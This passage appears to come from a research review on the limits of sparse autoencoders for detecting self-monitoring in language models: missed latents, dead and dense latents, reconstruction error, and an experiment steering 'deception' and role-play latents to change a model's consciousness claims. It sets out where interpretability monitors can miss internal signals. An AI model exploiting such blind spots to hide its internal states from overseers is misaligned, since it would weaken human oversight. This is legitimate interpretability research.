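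One test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with very good labels (scores of at least 0.9), 82, or about 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

The new passages seem to have been fair tests. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

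Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Among SAEs of the same width, it rose with L0. Absorption would produce both trends, but Tian and colleagues didn't measure how many of the misses it caused.

These averages may be too optimistic for self-monitoring. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing on shortened versions of those passages. At a width of a million, these filters removed 79% of the latents. A latent that fires only when recall fails after a long conversation could easily be among them.

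The test also assumes that similar texts should activate the same latent, which isn't true of metacognitive latents. For example, GPT-4.1-mini might take a question that activates a latent tracking failed recall and write a similar one that the model under study can answer. The latent should stay silent, but the test would count this as a miss. To measure this latent's sensitivity properly, a researcher would have to check whether the model can answer each question before deciding whether the latent should fire.

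### Losing a place among the top k

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also fall silent because other latents are stronger. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the latents active on the originals stayed active on the paraphrases. They trained GPT-2 SAEs with three widths and three values of k.

For rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the average share that stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Changing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 made hardly any difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so anyone checking only this usual measure of quality would have missed the problem.

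Allowing more latents to fire (a larger k) makes them less reliable because the scores near the cutoff lie closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, just inside the cutoff, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

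A weak uncertainty latent could drop out in the same way. A long technical question might activate many strong latents for its subject, leaving no place for the weaker one that signals that the model doesn't know the answer. The uncertainty latent could then be silent on complicated questions and active on simple ones, even if the model was equally uncertain about both. Unlike in absorption, there may be no other latent carrying the signal, so it may be missing from the reconstruction altogether.

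This result seems to conflict with the finding that sensitivity rises with L0, but the studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues used new passages and included most latents that fired often enough to test. Huang and colleagues used paraphrases and found the decline in rare latents. They also averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, so their figures may not describe how latents behave on individual tokens. In a Gemma model, they varied only the width, so the effect of k there is unclear.

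### Testing absorption on uncertainty

None of these studies measured absorption, hedging or sensitivity on a self-monitoring feature. Chanin and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so, but uncertainty is harder to test than spelling. A researcher can see that "short" starts with S, but has to infer what the model knows from its answers. A lucky guess can look like knowledge, and a probe trained on such answers will also make mistakes.

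Another difficulty is that the general latent's silence may be correct. The model could represent uncertainty about medicine separately from uncertainty about songs, with no shared feature for a medical latent to absorb. A researcher could test this by estimating the uncertainty direction from questions about songs and athletes, then measuring it on medical questions that the model gets wrong.

If the direction is strong on the medical questions while the general latent is silent, and a medical latent contributes it to the reconstruction, absorption is the likely explanation. Ablating only that component of the medical latent should make the model less likely to decline. If the direction is weak on those questions, the general latent's silence is accurate. The model may track its uncertainty about medicine in some other way or not at all.

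## What could dead and dense latents hide?

Many dictionaries contain dead latents, which almost never fire, and dense latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens. Both are hard to label, so researchers often set them aside. This could matter for the search for self-monitoring, since a rare signal might never get a working latent, and a signal that is always present might appear only in a dense latent that nobody examines.

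### Why latents die

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. If ReLU or the TopK rule sets its activation to zero on a token, a small change to its encoder weights doesn't change the reconstruction, so training on that token doesn't update those weights. A latent that is zero on every token therefore tends to stay zero.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest with only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues used the same definition and found that up to 90% of latents died in SAEs for GPT-2 when they did nothing to prevent it. With preventive measures, only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

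Some latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the average activation, μ. At the start of training, when the SAE's offsets are zero, a latent with encoder direction w computes

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the same for every token, so a large negative value keeps the latent at zero on all tokens and a large positive value makes it fire on all of them. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the size of μ relative to the variation between tokens predicted the initial share of dead latents, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents silenced by ReLU and 0.89 for those silenced by TopK.

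Setting the offset c to the centre of the activations before training fixes this by removing the constant term. Dead latents seem to be less of a problem in language models. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, while more than 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, though this may not extend to dictionaries with millions of latents. Too high a learning rate or sparsity penalty can also kill latents later in training.

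### How researchers revive them

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE rebuilds badly. Gao and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, they flag a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for some number of tokens, typically 10 million. They then take the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and have the strongest few hundred dead latents produce an estimate of it, ê. The full loss becomes

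L + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is typically 1/32. This gives dead latents something to learn from. Gao and colleagues also start each latent's encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction, and they attribute most of their improvement to these two measures together.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to vectors that summarise passages for a search engine, AuxK cut the number of dead latents from about 2,713 of 9,216 to 38. But Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK doesn't help latents whose input to ReLU is always negative. *Aligned Training* (2026) tries to prevent latents from dying by constraining how the SAE trains. It reports almost no dead latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, compared with roughly 20% in standard ReLU SAEs.

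A dead latent is unlikely to hide a self-monitoring signal, because it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and its direction may have barely changed from its random initialization. The main problem is lost capacity, since a dictionary with 22 million dead latents has that many fewer to represent rare features.

However, some latents that count as dead do fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found latents that fired too rarely to register within the window used to detect dead ones. If a latent fires independently on one token in 100 million, it has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. A latent for a state that arises only in long conversations could also look dead in a sample of web text.

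Revival methods could even destroy such a latent. Resampling would replace its weights. If the latent has a small positive value on ordinary tokens, AuxK might change it more gradually by training it to reconstruct common errors on those tokens. No study has tested whether this happens to self-monitoring latents.

### How common does an event have to be?

Preventing dead latents doesn't ensure that a rare feature gets its own latent. Suppose an event occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a latent for it would reduce squared error by 10 units each time. Averaged over all tokens, that reduction is 10/1,000 = 0.01. If another event occurs on 1 token in 1,000,000 and its latent would reduce the error by 50 units each time, the average reduction is 50/1,000,000 = 0.00005. The loss therefore favours the common event's latent 200 times more strongly, even though the rare event's latent reduces the error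 five times as much whenever it fires.

Rare self-monitoring would be like the event that occurs once in a million tokens. To match the common event, representing it would have to reduce squared error by 10,000 units each time. Squared error grows with the square of a direction's strength, so the rare direction would need to be about 32 times as strong as the common one, ignoring the sparsity penalty.

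Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency affects whether real dictionaries have a latent for it. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), counted how often each appeared in text like the SAEs' training data, and checked for a matching latent. The chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. They conclude that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

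By this rule, the dictionary with 12 million working latents would probably have a latent for an event that occurs once in a million tokens, but a dictionary of 16,000 probably wouldn't. Reviving every dead latent in Claude's largest dictionary would lower the frequency threshold only about threefold. But the rule comes from concepts with names that a program can count, and failed recall has no such name. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in Claude's mattered, because the two were so similar.

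It isn't clear how rare self-monitoring is. Failed recall may be fairly common, since ordinary text contains many names that a small model hasn't learned. But a state that arises only when a researcher alters the model's activations would never occur in normal SAE training. A latent specific to that state wouldn't reduce the training loss, so any latent that fires during such an experiment must be in the dictionary for another reason.

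A missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A combination of broader latents can also identify something specific. They note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to pick out New York City. Failed recall could similarly appear as a combination of latents for obscurity, questions and hesitation, none of which looks metacognitive by itself.

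One way to find a rare feature is to train the SAE on text where the feature occurs more often. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models only on medical text, and these explained up to 20% more variance than conventional ones. A researcher could similarly train an SAE on questions that the model often fails to answer. If the rare event in the example occurred on 1 token in 100, a latent for it would be worth 0.5 per token, or 50 times as much as the common event was. The researcher would then have to rule out latents that only reflect the chosen text.

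### Latents that fire all the time

Each latent in an SAE is supposed to fire on few tokens, but the usual penalties limit only the average number of latents active per token. Ten latents that each fire on 1% of tokens add as much to L0 as one latent that fires on 10%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore argue that neither an L0 penalty nor TopK does much to prevent dense latents that improve the reconstruction.

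Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, asked whether these latents represent something in the language model or are artifacts of training. They defined a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't take negative values, so an SAE needs two of them to cover a quantity that varies in both directions. To measure this, they gave each latent i a score:

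s = max over j of sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) · sim(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e and d are encoder and decoder directions, and sim is cosine similarity. If another latent has opposite encoder and decoder directions, both similarities are −1 and the score is 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The workshop version of this work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that the two latents in a pair never fire together.

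Sun and colleagues then tested where dense latents come from. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. They found the same pattern in SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

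This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses all of it. Dense latents probably account for more of the variance than the same number of ordinary latents, so the control may have removed a less important part of the activations. In the workshop version, SAEs with different seeds also recovered the same dense subspace but divided it into different latents, so it is better to study the subspace than any one latent's label.

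Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes, using a cutoff for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token | More than 20% of the encoder's length lies in ten such directions |
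| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Latents for sentence and paragraph position were most common in early layers, and context-binding latents in middle layers. In the model's last layer, layer 25, 20% of the dense latents were alphabet latents and 40% were nullspace latents. Across the model, the classes together cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

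Context-binding latents show that top contexts can reveal little about a dense latent. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. For some pairs, steering with one latent made Gemma write about the topic that the latent had marked in that text. An AI judge usually couldn't match this new writing to examples of the same latent from other texts.

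A pair like this could distinguish the assistant from the user in a conversation. A labeller who saw only conversations might then call one of the latents a self-model, even though the same latent might mark text about a casino in another document.

### Would a self-model be dense?

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model stores position in every activation because position is always relevant to the next token. Other information may be stored in every activation for the same reason. A chat model has to write as the assistant throughout its reply, and the reliability of its own prediction matters at every token. If a model represents these things continuously, they could easily appear as dense latents.

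Common search methods would tend to miss dense latents. A latent for "I am Claude" that was active throughout every conversation would have failed Templeton and colleagues' weather-question filter. Ferrando and colleagues' score for known and unknown names doesn't account for how strongly a latent fires, so a confidence latent that fired on every name, but twice as strongly on known ones, would have scored zero.

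Some researchers also train SAEs to avoid dense latents. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's firing rate, because labels predicted a latent's activity less well the more often it fired. The penalty removed most of the dense latents from SAEs for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B and made reconstruction slightly worse. But they weren't sure that removing dense latents was right. The latents might be meaningful, or the penalty might only split each one into several that are just as hard to interpret.

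Splitting is likely because it lowers the total penalty. Suppose the extra term equals the ordinary penalty at a firing rate of 10%. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens then has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while ten latents that each fire on 1% have a combined penalty of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. A continuous confidence signal might therefore be split into ten narrow latents with labels such as "hesitation in legal text".

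A constant self-model might not appear in any latent. If a direction has the same strength on every token, the SAE can rebuild it with the offset c, which has no label and no top contexts. Only the part that varies needs latents. Text that mixes conversations with web pages would help reveal such a self-model, because a representation of the assistant should be stronger in the conversations.

There are also good reasons to doubt that dense latents contain a self-model. Most of a language model's training text is by and about people, so a permanent representation of the model itself would often be useless for predicting the next word. The classes Sun and colleagues identified mostly concern grammar, position and spelling. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, but that is no reason to think a self-model is among them.

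A high firing rate can also be a sign of a badly trained SAE. The most extreme case in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is an SAE for a Pythia model in which about 10% of latents fired on more than 90% of tokens. The model probably didn't need thousands of separate features almost all the time, and the constant offset that Simon and colleagues describe can produce such latents.

A better search would look for latents that are dense only where a self-model should be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used a similar method for languages, keeping latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language and then selecting those specific to a single language. For self-models, a researcher could compare the model's own replies with the user's messages and with other chatbots' replies, matched for subject and style.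 A latent that is dense only in the model's own replies would be worth testing further, though it might still represent the assistant's role.

### Scaling down the scores

Confidence is the best candidate for a dense self-monitoring signal, because researchers have found components that regulate it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, from zero when one token has all the probability to a maximum when every token is equally likely.

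These neurons write strongly to the residual stream, but almost entirely in directions that the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, maps to nearly zero. They affect the scores through the normalization step just before the matrix. This step rescales every activation vector to a standard size. Suppose a neuron adds a component at right angles to the rest of the vector and √3 times as long. The vector becomes √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long, so normalization halves the rest of it, and every score is about halved too.

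If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the scores changes these to 73% and 27%, so the model is less confident, but the same token is still the most likely.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing a neuron at its average value and measuring the effect on the model's loss, with and without the normalization scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and most of it for some.

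Some dense latents seem to capture the same mechanism. Sun and colleagues found a pair of nullspace latents at layer 25 whose combined activity closely tracked the entropy of Gemma's output. Removing their direction lowered the entropy, and freezing the normalization scale greatly reduced this effect. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so we can't tell what a latent does just from knowing it is a nullspace latent.

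This pair tracks and changes how uncertain the model's output is, but that isn't enough to call it metacognitive, because the output's entropy isn't the same as the model's ignorance. After "My favourite colour is", many words are plausible even if the model knows everything relevant. A model can also be confident about a false answer.

A stronger objection is that the pair is in the last layer, so these latents can affect only the scores for the next token and can't inform decisions elsewhere in the network. An earlier layer might contain a usable representation of uncertainty that helps determine their activations, but the correlation with entropy doesn't show that such a representation exists.

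Regulating confidence requires some information about when a prediction is unreliable. Stolfo and colleagues found that when a passage repeats and the model predicts that the repetition will continue, entropy neurons make the model less confident in that prediction. As a result, it is less confidently wrong when the repetition stops. The neurons might be responding to the model's own copying process, which would be a very simple kind of self-monitoring, or just to the repetition in the text.

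### Regulating uncertainty or representing it

Several experiments could distinguish a latent that represents the model's uncertainty from one that only scales the output, but no one has run any of them on the latents that Sun and colleagues found.

The simplest test is to take questions with the same output entropy, half of which the model answers correctly, and compare the latent's activity on the two halves. A latent that only tracks output entropy should be equally active on both. If it is more active on the wrong answers, it also carries information about whether the model knows the answer. The researcher would have to match the questions for subject and obscurity too, or the latent might be tracking those.

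In a second experiment, the researcher would change the latent while the model processes a question, then ask the model, "Are you sure?" Scaling the scores can move the probability of "yes" from 88% to 73%, but it can't make "no" the more likely answer. If "no" becomes more likely than "yes", and the effect persists when the researcher freezes the final normalization scale, the latent must be doing more than scaling the output. The change should stay within the latent's normal range and lower the model's stated confidence without making it say "no" to unrelated questions.

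This experiment needs a latent from an earlier layer, so that the model can use the signal after the latent fires. The researcher could trace which later components read the latent's direction and block the path to each one in turn. If blocking the path to the final normalization changes only the sharpness of the prediction, and blocking another path stops the model from declining questions it can't answer, then the model uses the signal both to regulate uncertainty and to decline questions. If the latent's only path leads to the normalization, it regulates uncertainty, but there is no reason to think that the model can report the signal or use it for anything else.

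## What might lie in the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct?

Dead and dense latents are part of the dictionary, so a researcher can examine them. But an SAE also fails to reconstruct part of nearly every activation, and no latent represents that part. If a self-monitoring signal lies there, labelling every latent won't reveal it.

### Measuring what is missing

Researchers usually compare the size of the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, with how much the activations vary around their average, μ:

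share of variance unexplained = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²

The variance explained is one minus this share. Another measure is the effect on the language model's predictions. The researcher replaces x with x̂ while the model runs and records how much its loss rises. (This is the language model's own loss, which is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability.)

The added loss can be large even when the unexplained variance is small, because squared error weights each direction by its variance, regardless of how later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE with 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Changing the activations along that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output, from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary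 Learning*, had only two latents near that direction.

A direction with little variance can also strongly affect a model's output. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Gurnee and co-workers (2026), who looked for the part of a concept's vector that makes the model more likely to produce particular words. This part contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was replaced. The experiment used proprietary models, and no one seems to have replicated it. It also didn't test whether an SAE's reconstruction keeps this part of the vector.

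The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than ordinary SAEs, but the model's predictions degraded less when their reconstructions replaced its activations at several layers at once.

Even the added loss can look small on some scales. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet that SAE scores 98.2% on a common scale where 100% is the normal loss and 0% is the loss when the whole activation is set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, a score of 98.2% would mean that the loss had risen by 0.18.

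### How large a signal could the error hide?

Suppose an activation has norm 100 after subtracting the average activation, and the SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. The error then has a squared norm of 1,000, out of 10,000 for the activation, and a norm of about 32. A self-monitoring signal of norm 5 has a squared norm of 25, or 0.25% of the variance, so the error could contain 40 such signals at right angles to one another. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so by the same arithmetic their errors could contain up to 140.

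An SAE could therefore explain 99.75% of the variance and miss this signal completely. If the signal occurred on 1% of tokens, missing it would leave an additional 0.0025% of the variance unexplained.

The SAE could also easily drop the signal in favor of stronger ones. If 50 active latents at right angles contribute equally to the 90% that the SAE explains, each contributes a squared norm of 180, or a norm of about 13. In a TopK SAE with k set to 50, a latent for a signal of norm 5 would then be too weak to stay active. This is a rough estimate, since real latents vary a lot in strength.

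None of this is evidence that the signal exists. The error could equally contain information about football scores or the names of rivers, and the same argument applies to any feature that a dictionary seems to lack. To get further, we need to know what the error contains and whether the model uses it.

### Predicting the error from the activation

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the errors of public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It fits linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and tests the regressions on the rest.

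A regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation between tokens in the squared norm of the error, depending on the SAE. The figure in the paper's abstract is over 90%. Token identity, the number of active latents and the norm of the activation were much worse predictors, at least in later layers.

Another regression predicted the error vector itself and accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance, typically about half. The SAE shrinking its reconstructions could explain part of this, since the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals. Shrinkage would not explain all of it, because errors from shrinkage alone would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and the predicted errors had a similarity of about 0.5.

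One would expect features missing from the dictionary to appear in the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the activation. If an SAE never reconstructs some direction, its error always contains the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute. Thresholds cause errors that no linear map can fully predict. If a latent's threshold is 3, a feature of strength 2 leaves an error of 2, while a feature of strength 4 leaves none.

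Engels and colleagues ran three tests of whether the linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error differ. They first tried to predict each part's squared norm from the activation, which should be easy for a sum of nearly perpendicular features. The prediction worked less well for the nonlinear part. They then trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its labels were about 5 percentage points less accurate. Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction as the model ran. Both parts reduced the extra loss caused by the reconstruction roughly in proportion to their size.

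They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn than the linear part does, but the differences are modest. An SAE could explain 41% of the nonlinear part, and the model's predictions depend on that part. A self-monitoring signal that exceeds its latent's threshold on some tokens and falls below it on others would also leave nonlinear error, so researchers shouldn't search only the linear part.

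### Would a larger SAE capture it?

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths on the same tokens. They predicted a larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the widths were far apart. Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but mostly on the same tokens. If a model monitors itself mainly in contexts that SAEs reconstruct badly, training a wider SAE may not help much.

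In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the SAE got wider, provided L0 didn't change. If this continues, widening the SAE will never remove it. They also project that some linear error will remain at very large widths. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that their scaling curves fit better with a minimum error that no number of latents could eliminate, and suggested that it might be unstructured noise.

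Changing the training text may be a better way to find the features an SAE misses. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs they had trained on medical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. This suggests that some of the linearly predictable error in general-purpose SAEs consists of features they could have learned. If an SAE trained on questions that a model often fails to answer also left less of this error, a researcher could examine the latents that account for the difference.

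### Do the errors matter more than noise?

According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This could mean that SAEs tend to leave out information the model particularly needs.

However, a random direction may be too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers may hardly respond to changes in directions where activations vary little. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim) used a baseline that better reflects this variation, and the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. The errors still damage the model's predictions, but the comparison gives no reason to think that they contain especially important information, let alone self-monitoring.

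### Error nodes

Researchers who trace circuits can't ignore the error, because a circuit made only of latents would leave out part of what the model computes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error and treat both as parts of the model. They make each latent a node in the circuit and the whole error vector at each place an "error node". The errors of their SAEs for Pythia-70M contained 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations.

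They used this method to study how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, they compared "The teacher" with "The teachers" and estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if one node took its value from the other phrase. A large change means the node carries information about number, even if nobody can say what the node represents.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. But removing just a few important latents eliminated the model's performance on the task even with every error node in place, so the error nodes were not sufficient without those latents.

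*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses error nodes, even with SAEs at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Edits to latents usually leave the error unchanged, as in the steering procedure of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), so a monitoring signal in the error would remain. A researcher could then ablate every self-related latent, see no change in the model's behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't monitor itself.

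### Removing the errors and restoring the latents

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examines one such circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages. Performance fell to 13% of normal, on a scale where 0% is performance with every node averaged. They then restored about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and performance recovered to roughly 75% to 85%.

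The errors may contain intermediate steps in computing those latents, or complete features that the SAEs missed. A commenter on the post suggested that the error may only keep the activation within the range that later layers can handle. The researchers replied that copying an error from a sentence with a different subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the error carries information about the sentence it came from. The commenter agreed that this made the range explanation much weaker, though the error could both carry information and keep the activation in range.

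### A test for self-monitoring

Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment on a self-monitoring behaviour. A good one to test would be declining to answer questions about unknown names. Che and Li found that the published known- and unknown-name latents account for little of this behaviour in Gemma. The rest of the signal could lie in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

To find out, a researcher could take matched questions about a known and an unknown name, split the activation at the end of each name into the reconstruction and the error, and pair each reconstruction with each error, which gives four combinations. The table shows what to expect from a model that always answers questions about the known name and declines those about the unknown one.

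| Reconstruction from | Error from | If the signal is in the latents | If the signal is in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | Known name | Answers | Answers |
| Known name | Unknown name | Answers | Declines |
| Unknown name | Known name | Declines | Answers |
| Unknown name | Unknown name | Declines | Declines |

Swapping errors in this way is better than deleting them because it leaves an error of normal size. If the model stops declining when the researcher deletes the error, it may have lost a monitoring signal, or it may simply be working badly. The mixed activations are still unnatural after a swap, so the researcher should also swap errors between two known names, which shouldn't make the model decline.

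Training a classifier to recognise unknown names from the SAE's reconstruction error would give weaker evidence than swapping errors. An SAE's training data contains few examples of any obscure name, so the SAE may reconstruct such names badly, and the classifier could succeed just by detecting large errors. For the same reason, the researcher should match the sizes of the swapped errors.

If the error from an unknown name does make the model decline, the next step is to find the direction responsible and remove only that. If the model then stops declining questions about unknown names but still answers questions about known ones and writes normally, that would be good evidence that it uses a signal outside the dictionary to decide whether to answer. The researcher would still have to show that the signal tracks failed recall and not just how obscure the name is.

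### States that ordinary text doesn't produce

An SAE learns to reconstruct activations from ordinary text or conversations, but some self-monitoring experiments create very different activations. In concept injection, for example, a researcher adds a concept's direction to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that an SAE can give badly misleading results on unfamiliar input. They computed a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and ran it through an SAE. The most active latent had a value of 95.04. The same latent was also the most active, at 89.06, when they ran a vector of zeros through the SAE. Most of the other leading latents were the same too, so the result gave almost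 no information about corrigibility.

The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's fixed offsets overwhelmed it. Making the vector longer didn't help, because normal activations share a large constant component that the offsets are there to cancel. A steering vector lacks this component because it is the difference between two sets of activations.

Concept injection avoids most of this trouble if the researcher runs the SAE on the altered activation rather than on the vector alone, since the constant component is then still present. Another problem that Mayne and colleagues found can remain, because a steering vector may reduce some features, but latents can't go below zero. If a latent is at 3 and the injected vector lowers its input by 5, the latent stops at 0 and its contribution omits the remaining 2 units of the decrease. The same vector can also activate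 an unrelated latent whose direction is nearly opposite to that of the latent it lowers. In one example, a latent that rarely fired on the prompts became active because the vector pointed against another latent's direction, which had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with its own.

The dictionary may well have a latent for the injected concept that fires more strongly than usual, so the concept may be easy to reconstruct. The model's reaction in later layers is harder to reconstruct. If the model detects that something is wrong with its activations, the dictionary is unlikely to have a latent for that state, and the SAE may leave much of it in the reconstruction error.

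Researchers can at least measure how much of the activity an SAE fails to reconstruct. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses SAEs to steer image classifiers, treats a high share of unexplained variance as a warning that an SAE is unreliable on a given set of images. Steering despite this warning made classification substantially worse on some unfamiliar sets, including one of aircraft. In a concept injection experiment, a researcher could compare the unexplained variance at each later layer with and without the injection. If the injection raised it from 10% to 40%, the researcher could conclude very little from a supposed self-monitoring latent staying inactive.

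Any large disturbance could raise the error, so a rise wouldn't show that the model had detected the injection. The researcher would need to inject the same concept at the same strength many times and compare the trials where the model reports something unusual with those where it doesn't. If the errors differ before the model starts its answer, and swapping them between trials changes what the model reports, then the error contains something that the report depends on.

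## Do latents labelled "deception" or "AI disclaimer" control what a model says about itself?

Swapping reconstruction errors would test whether a self-report depends on something outside the dictionary. Researchers have already tested whether self-reports depend on latents inside it. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) suppressed and amplified latents labelled as deception or role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. The model claimed to be conscious far more often when they suppressed these latents. They take this as a sign that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

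### Steering deception and role-play

The experiment begins by prompting the model to focus on its own focusing, to keep feeding its output back into its input, and to avoid abstract or third-person explanations. The prompt doesn't mention consciousness. In an earlier experiment with this prompt, seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported some subjective experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In the control trials, the models were asked for a history of the Roman Empire, asked for ideas about consciousness, or given no preliminary task. Six of the seven almost never reported experience in these trials. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which reported it in every trial without a preliminary task.

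For Llama, the researchers used an SAE from the company Goodfire and chose latents with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After Llama responded to the prompt, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. They steered with one latent at a time, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6 and with ten random seeds per setting. For each of the six latents they present, Llama said yes almost every time when they suppressed the latent, and much less often when they amplified it.

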